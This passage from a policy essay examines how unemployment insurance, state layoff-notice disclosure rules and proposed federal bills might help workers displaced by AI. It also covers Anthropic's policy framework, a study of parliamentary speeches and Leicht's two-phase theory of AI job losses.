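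The threshold would need to be much lower than the 5 percent that states use for all workers. In the example of 3 million people, unemployment triples to 9 percent. If only 27 percent of the unemployed receive benefits, the claims rate rises from about 0.8 to 2.6 percent. That is still below 5 percent, but a trigger based on a doubling of the claims rate would activate.

The trigger should compare current unemployment with its level in a fixed period before the rise. Otherwise it would turn off once high unemployment had lasted a couple of years, as Extended Benefits do. Requiring a minimum number of claimants would also prevent a few layoffs in a tiny occupation from activating it.

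The cost would be modest. Paying the average $475 a week to all 180,000 newly unemployed workers for another 26 weeks would cost:

180,000 × 26 × $475 ≈ $2.2 billion

That is about 6 percent of what states spent on regular benefits in the 2025 fiscal year. The total would grow if layoffs continued or several occupations qualified, but many people would find work before using all 26 weeks.

Getting good data would be harder. The monthly household survey covers about 60,000 households, or roughly one in 2,200. An occupation with 50,000 workers might have 23 people in the survey, so one person losing a job would raise its unemployment rate by more than 4 points. States' claims records would work better because they cover every claimant. But each record would need a detailed and consistent occupation code. Employers would also have to add the same code to the quarterly wage reports they already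 file, so that states could count how many people still worked in the occupation.

With occupational triggers, marketers might qualify for 52 weeks of benefits and salespeople for 26, so a laid-off worker who had done both jobs would have a strong reason to claim to be a marketer. States could use the occupation the employer had reported before the layoff, but some people would still get fewer weeks because of an arbitrary classification. Broader occupational groups would reduce this problem, though they might also hide the job losses that the trigger is supposed to detect.

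The trigger would also miss jobs that disappear without layoffs, because these produce hardly any new claims. States could add falling employment in an occupation as a warning sign, but employment can also fall because workers are leaving for better jobs.

Extra weeks of benefits might encourage people to wait for jobs in a shrinking occupation. To avoid this, states could let workers use the money for training, or offer wage insurance to those who take a lower-paid job elsewhere. Longer regular benefits for everyone would be simpler because states wouldn't have to judge which occupations are shrinking. But they would cost more, because they would also cover people whose occupations were still hiring.

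As with other insurance, Congress would probably find an occupational trigger easiest to pass before anyone knew which occupations would qualify.

### The response on the five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Regular unemployment insurance | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | About $7,100 per average claim, but only about $1,900 when spread over all unemployed people | Same weekly amount as regular benefits |
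| Share reached | About 27 percent of the unemployed | Nobody since April 2022 |
| Speed | A first payment usually covered about two weeks in 2019 | Starts only after a state's unemployment has passed a trigger |
| Duration | Usually up to 26 weeks, with a range of 12 to 30 between states | Up to 13 or 20 more weeks |
| Compensation or restriction | Compensation | Compensation |

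## Laws and proposals aimed at AI job losses

By December 2026, three American states either asked employers to disclose when AI contributes to a mass layoff or had passed a law that will require it. These rules don't give laid-off workers any money. Members of Congress had introduced bills to fund retraining, public jobs or income support, but Congress hadn't passed them, so workers who lost jobs to AI still had to rely mainly on ordinary unemployment insurance.

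### Layoff notices in New York, Connecticut and California

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require larger employers to give notice before a mass layoff or closure. New York was the first of the three states to use these notices to ask about AI. According to National Law Review, the state's form has included a checkbox since March 2025 for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology.

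More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

Employers are more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers blamed AI for 54,694 announced job cuts nationwide in the first 11 months of 2025. New York has about 6 percent of the country's jobs, so its proportional share would be about 3,300 cuts. Some of those would have been in layoffs too small to require a notice, and some companies may have exaggerated AI's role to impress investors, but a count of zero is still hard to believe. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance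 on what counts.

Connecticut's version, part of a broader AI law, took effect in October 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, and it takes effect in July 2027. The state will publish a quarterly summary of the job losses employers report. The bill changed considerably in the legislature (law firm Ogletree Deakins; Thomson Reuters, 2026; Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

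| Version of the California bill | Notice | Smallest layoff covered | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | 90 days | 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less | Whole or primary cause |
| June 2026 draft | 60 days | 50 workers within 30 days | Whole cause |
| Signed in September 2026 | 60 days, as before | 50 workers, as before | Whole or substantial cause |

The June wording would have been almost useless, since a company can nearly always find a second reason for a layoff. The final wording is better, but the law adds information to notices employers already had to send. It doesn't change the size thresholds, notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California's unions sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

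If 1,000 California firms each laid off five translators, none would have to file a notice. The early draft might have covered some of these layoffs, because five people are a quarter of the staff at a 20-person firm.

New York's legislature has passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many jobs it had created. They would also have to report positions left unfilled because of AI, which layoff notices don't cover. On August 27, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

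### Federal bills to count the losses

Two bills in Congress would collect similar information nationally. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under this bill, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results. A House version followed in June 2026.

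Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which relies more on surveys, in December 2025. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, track how people move between affected jobs and set up a research hub in the Department of Labor. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on how they use AI would be voluntary.

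Witnesses at a July 2026 Senate hearing on the subject mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs an Indianapolis workforce group, was more worried that AI would disrupt the career paths through which people gain experience. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked Congress to add occupations to the wage records employers already file. This could be the hearing's most useful idea for workers in a single occupation, because states could then see that translators, for example, were losing work even if no employer admitted that AI was responsible. The records could also support the kind of occupational trigger for unemployment benefits described earlier.

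Other bipartisan bills are about training people to use AI. The AI Workforce Training Act would let companies deduct 30 percent of approved training costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year, according to Liberty Nation. The training might help an accountant keep a job, but someone who has already lost one has no employer to claim the deduction.

### Bills that would pay for help

Warner also has a bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), that would create a fund for training and other help. The money would come from AI infrastructure rather than from the use of AI. Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of their difficulties.

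Instead, the labour secretary would use evidence such as benefit claims, wage records and hiring trends to give priority to certain groups. These include workers in occupations that the secretary identifies as exposed to AI or facing declining demand, anyone receiving unemployment benefits, workers whose hours or earnings have fallen materially, and recent graduates facing weak hiring. Unemployment insurance usually doesn't help a translator whose clients now pay less or a graduate who never got a first job, but both could get help under this proposal without having been laid off.

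The bill would do much less to replace lost income. It would fund training accounts and support such as child care, housing and health benefits, but it includes wage insurance and unemployment benefits only as options for pilot projects. Students on some of the funded courses would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out. On a $9,000 course, each payment would be $3,000, which is a serious risk for someone with no wages.

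Congress would also have to approve spending from the fund in its regular budget laws, even after collecting the money. The priority groups would include millions of people, so displaced translators could qualify and still get nothing if the fund were small.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposed a similar fund, the AI Horizon Fund, in a policy roadmap called *AI for America*. His *Kelly Releases AI for America* reproduces news reports that major AI developers and companies using their technology would contribute, and that the money would also go towards energy systems. On September 29, 2026, he introduced a bill to create a worker fund, the Make AI Work for Americans Act. Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes it as a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. These categories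 are broad enough to include almost any displaced worker, but also to allow the money to be spent on other things.

Representative Greg Casar, also a Democrat, wants the government to create jobs. His AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text that AI models process), whichever is higher. The tax would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for work such as building housing and caring for children or the elderly. The tax rate would rise with unemployment so that the programme could grow, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

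Unlike a training voucher, a public job would pay a displaced translator a wage, though the work might have little to do with translation. But linking the tax rate to unemployment has the same weakness as the triggers in unemployment insurance. Gradual job losses would barely move the national unemployment rate, so the tax rate might hardly change.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | What starts or expands the aid | Who pays | Would it reach one displaced occupation? |
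|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's fund | Priority groups, including exposed occupations | Labour market data and annual budgets | A charge on AI infrastructure | Yes, but mostly with training |
| Kelly's fund | Workers, jobseekers and communities | A standing trust fund | Companies that gain most from AI | Possibly |
| Casar's jobs programme | People who take the jobs it creates | Grants, with a tax rate that rises with unemployment | Large AI companies | Partly, with jobs in other fields |
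| Automation Adjustment Assistance | Workers displaced by AI, or those in high-risk occupations | Data on automation and displacement | Possibly a tax on large companies' AI revenue | Yes, if the list includes it |
| Anthropic's framework | Depends on the measure | National unemployment of about 5 percent, 10 percent or more | General revenue, with AI taxes as a later option | Mainly at about 10 percent unemployment |

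All three bills would make AI companies pay, which is likely to be popular with voters and unpopular with some well-organised businesses. Wilson would have called this entrepreneurial politics.

### A new version of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The last two proposals in the table come from outside government. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) collected ideas from economists and policy researchers, though it didn't endorse them all. In one, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning proposed Automation Adjustment Assistance, which would start with about $700 million a year, close to what TAA used to get, and grow or shrink with the number of people AI displaced.

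TAA spent about $27,000 on each participant, so the starting budget would help:

$700 million ÷ $27,000 ≈ 26,000 people a year

That is less than a fifth of the job cuts employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. If AI displaced 8 million people over five years, or 1.6 million a year, giving them all the same help would cost about $43 billion a year. The plan's ability to expand is therefore its most important part. If each expansion needed a new vote in Congress, the programme could easily stay at $700 million, or about $440 per displaced worker.

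*Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025) proposes a programme that would avoid investigating every layoff by targeting workers in high-risk occupations. It would expand in response to data on automation and job changes. Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but was giving a personal view, also asked for special monitoring of the most vulnerable occupations and quarterly figures on how people move between occupations. Officials could use those figures to check whether a high-risk occupation was really in trouble.

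### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, according to Brookings. The company also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic (2026) matches policies to the national unemployment rate:

- At about 5 percent, the government would offer wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that retrain staff. It would also extend savings accounts to more people, starting with groups such as workers in exposed occupations.
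- At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and give special help to workers in the industries that AI hits hardest. Rules for companies could slow the pace of displacement.
- Above any previous peak, it might need a basic income, public ownership of AI investments or new taxes on AI.

The framework describes well the problem Klein worries about, in which headline figures look normal at 5 percent unemployment while workers may be struggling to adapt. Yet it reserves special help for hard-hit industries until unemployment reaches about 10 percent. If unemployment in one occupation rose by 6 percentage points, the national rate would go from 4 to 10 percent only if every other occupation had the same rise. Even Klein's 80 million lost jobs might not raise the rate that far if they were spread over five years.

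The framework's lowest level includes wage insurance, so a translator who took a worse-paid job could get some help straight away. The framework also recommends tracking wages and how many people have left the labour force, and setting up a government unit to follow AI's effects sector by sector. But someone who couldn't find a job would get no wage insurance, and Anthropic admits that the savings accounts wouldn't offset near-term losses because they need years to grow.

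In its review of the evidence, wage insurance had good results in the United States, but evaluations in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. A new American programme might therefore not repeat the success of the small TAA scheme.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate because an early tax on AI use or limit on automation would cost it money. The framework reserves both for when unemployment is much higher. But the company says it is willing to pay its fair share, and it supports reporting requirements that would apply to its own business.

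*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (Equitable Growth, 2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now.

### How to decide that AI caused a layoff

Suppose a publisher loses some customers, buys AI translation software and lays off ten translators. Without the software, it might have kept six of them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so even an honest employer couldn't say which six AI had displaced.

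The state notice rules let employers decide whether to attribute a layoff to AI, and their answers will depend on the consequences. Employers will tend to say no if a yes brings only bad publicity, and probably also if it raises their taxes. They have a reason to say yes if it entitles their former staff to extra benefits that someone else pays for, since that makes a layoff easier to defend. New York's count of zero is therefore weak evidence of how employers would answer if money depended on it.

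An investigator could check whether AI caused a job loss, as under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), but a company's adoption of AI doesn't appear in customs records the way imports do. Investigators could ask for software contracts, internal plans and data on who did the work before and after, but this would take time and might reveal trade secrets.

Casar's bill avoids the question for most workers, but its tax rules raise it again. Some AI models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them without buying tokens from the developer. A company using such a model would pay the tax only if the model was helping it reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to decide whether the company had saved on staff or produced more with the same people.

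Job losses from AI are easier to detect across a whole occupation than person by person. Suppose an occupation with 100,000 workers normally has 1,000 layoffs a month, and the number rises to 1,500 after AI arrives. It may be impossible to tell which 500 people lost their jobs because of AI, but the increase is clear. A programme could help all 1,500, at three times the cost of helping only the 500. The other 1,000 would have lost their jobs anyway, but they now face the same shortage of work.

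If the programme were only for AI displacement, officials would still have to rule out other causes, such as a recession. Warner's bill sensibly allows help when demand falls, whatever the cause, but it gives the labour secretary a lot of power. A secretary could add an occupation because its members live in an important state, or leave one out to save money. A published formula would be harder to manipulate, but it could miss a small occupation or one whose job title had recently changed.

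### What politicians propose in 33 parliaments

Political scientists have started to measure how politicians talk about AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They searched in many languages for those about AI and work, then used a large language model to classify what each one said and validated its coding.

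The model recorded whether speakers described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what they wanted to do about it. The researchers then used a statistical model to compare party families, such as greens and conservatives, while allowing for differences between countries, parties and years.

| Proposed response | Examples | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enable adoption and invest | Help for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
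| Regulate or restrict | Safeguards, a say for workers, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Train | Reskilling, lifelong learning, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensate | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Politicians mentioned helping AI spread 24 times as often as compensating the people it might hurt. Restricting AI and training workers each came up about nine times as often as compensation. The little support for compensation came almost entirely from the left.

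Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties mostly backed AI adoption, as mainstream conservatives did, even though several studies have found that people whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to support the radical right. The radical left was the strongest supporter of restriction. Parties in government were more enthusiastic about AI than those in opposition.

The 2.3 percent figure is a share of the responses mentioned, not of speeches. Less than 1 percent of speeches were about AI and work even in 2026, so compensation may have come up only a few hundred times. The figure also leaves out politicians who called for better unemployment benefits without mentioning AI. Politicians in countries with generous benefits may have less reason to demand more. The study counts taxes meant to discourage automation as restriction, even if the revenue would go to workers, as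 it would under a bill like Casar's.

Klein's claim fits these results, because few people had lost their jobs to AI in these years and few politicians proposed compensating them. But the study can't show that compensation would become more popular if losses grew. Its best evidence is about restriction, which had real support well before any mass displacement.

### What voters seem to want

A YouGov poll in January 2025, cited by Manning, found that 32 percent of Americans were concerned about their own job eventually being automated. Most people don't expect to need help, so they have little personal reason to pay for an insurance scheme.

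Surveys that Chueri and Törnberg reviewed suggest that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation, but don't necessarily support policies such as education and training. Politicians talk about training nine times as often as compensation, so they seem to be offering these workers the wrong policy. Training may be easier to offer because it can appeal both to people who want to prepare workers for AI and to those who want companies to use more AI.

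The same research finds that people also have views on the pace of change, including whether governments should slow AI down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to appeal to this concern with a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. Such a pause might save some jobs but would provide no support to people who had already lost theirs.

Support for large payments may also be weaker than it looks. Leicht notes a majority of Americans opposed a universal basic income in 2020, and expects opposition to grow once opponents tell voters they would pay more than they received. The insurance argument implies the same. But a poll on basic income is a poor guide to views on unemployment benefits, which cost much less and go only to people out of work.

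### Leicht's two phases

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI displacement to look like ordinary automation at first, even if AI eventually causes mass displacement. In this first phase, AI does some tasks better or more cheaply than people, but people still have to manage it and do the rest of the job. Some workers lose out, but total employment holds up because cheaper services attract more customers, people spend more on services that still need humans, and AI creates new jobs.

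The second phase begins once AI systems can run whole areas of work without people in so many fields that displaced workers have no other field to move into. People might still find work where AI's advantage is smallest, but falling computing costs would keep lowering the wage at which it made sense to hire them. Leicht guesses that the phases might be about five years apart, partly because training AI will be hard in fields where success is difficult to define.

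This sequence would make it harder to win support for a new social contract, such as a permanent income that doesn't depend on work. Employment figures would stay healthy for years before the second phase, so policymakers would conclude that the optimists had been right and stop listening to everyone else, just as larger reforms were becoming necessary. Leicht therefore advises reformers to explain the two phases now and avoid exaggerating early job losses.

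He doesn't think they should ignore the first phase. Modest measures such as wage insurance would prevent a lot of hardship and might also prevent political anger that would make bigger reform harder later.

There seems to be a realistic risk that bad data would make reformers look wrong even if they were right. At the July hearing, experts could already point out that there was no broad loss of jobs, and a defender of the status quo could cite New York's figures, which showed no AI layoffs at 160 companies.

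But the theory is also convenient for reformers, because it lets them treat low unemployment as consistent with their prediction. Leicht recognises that they need signs outsiders can check. One possible sign is how quickly people from exposed occupations find comparable work in other fields. In Sweden, laid-off office workers in the most exposed occupations were still finding jobs about as quickly as others in 2025, which looks like the first phase. If they started taking much longer to find work while the economy was growing, that would count against the optimists' view.

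The gap between the phases could be much shorter than five years if AI learns to do unfamiliar work faster than Leicht expects. That might prevent a long period of reassuring figures, but it might also leave less time to build new institutions.

### Bills before a crisis

Lawmakers have started proposing reforms without waiting for mass unemployment. Between July and October 2026, Warner, Kelly and Casar introduced their bills and Ron Wyden published his draft reform of unemployment insurance. In an earlier essay, Leicht complained that nobody had a plan that a mainstream politician would happily introduce as a bill the next day, but that is no longer true.

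However, a politician can introduce a bill to claim an issue early without persuading a majority or raising any money. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to revive TAA, but its former participants are still waiting for the program to return. The burst of proposals is therefore evidence that politicians expect AI job losses to matter to voters, but only weak evidence that a small group of displaced workers will get help.

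Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses and can give these proposals hearings and votes. But President Trump can veto them, and overriding his veto of a new tax on AI companies would take two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

The reporting bills have better prospects because they cost little and already have Republican sponsors. If only these bills pass, the government may know much more about who is losing work to AI but have no new money to help them. Better data could still make a later programme possible, especially if the data covered occupations. It would be more useful to pass the programme at the same time, with an occupational trigger for payments, so that reformers wouldn't need to win an argument about mass unemployment when it seemed least likely.
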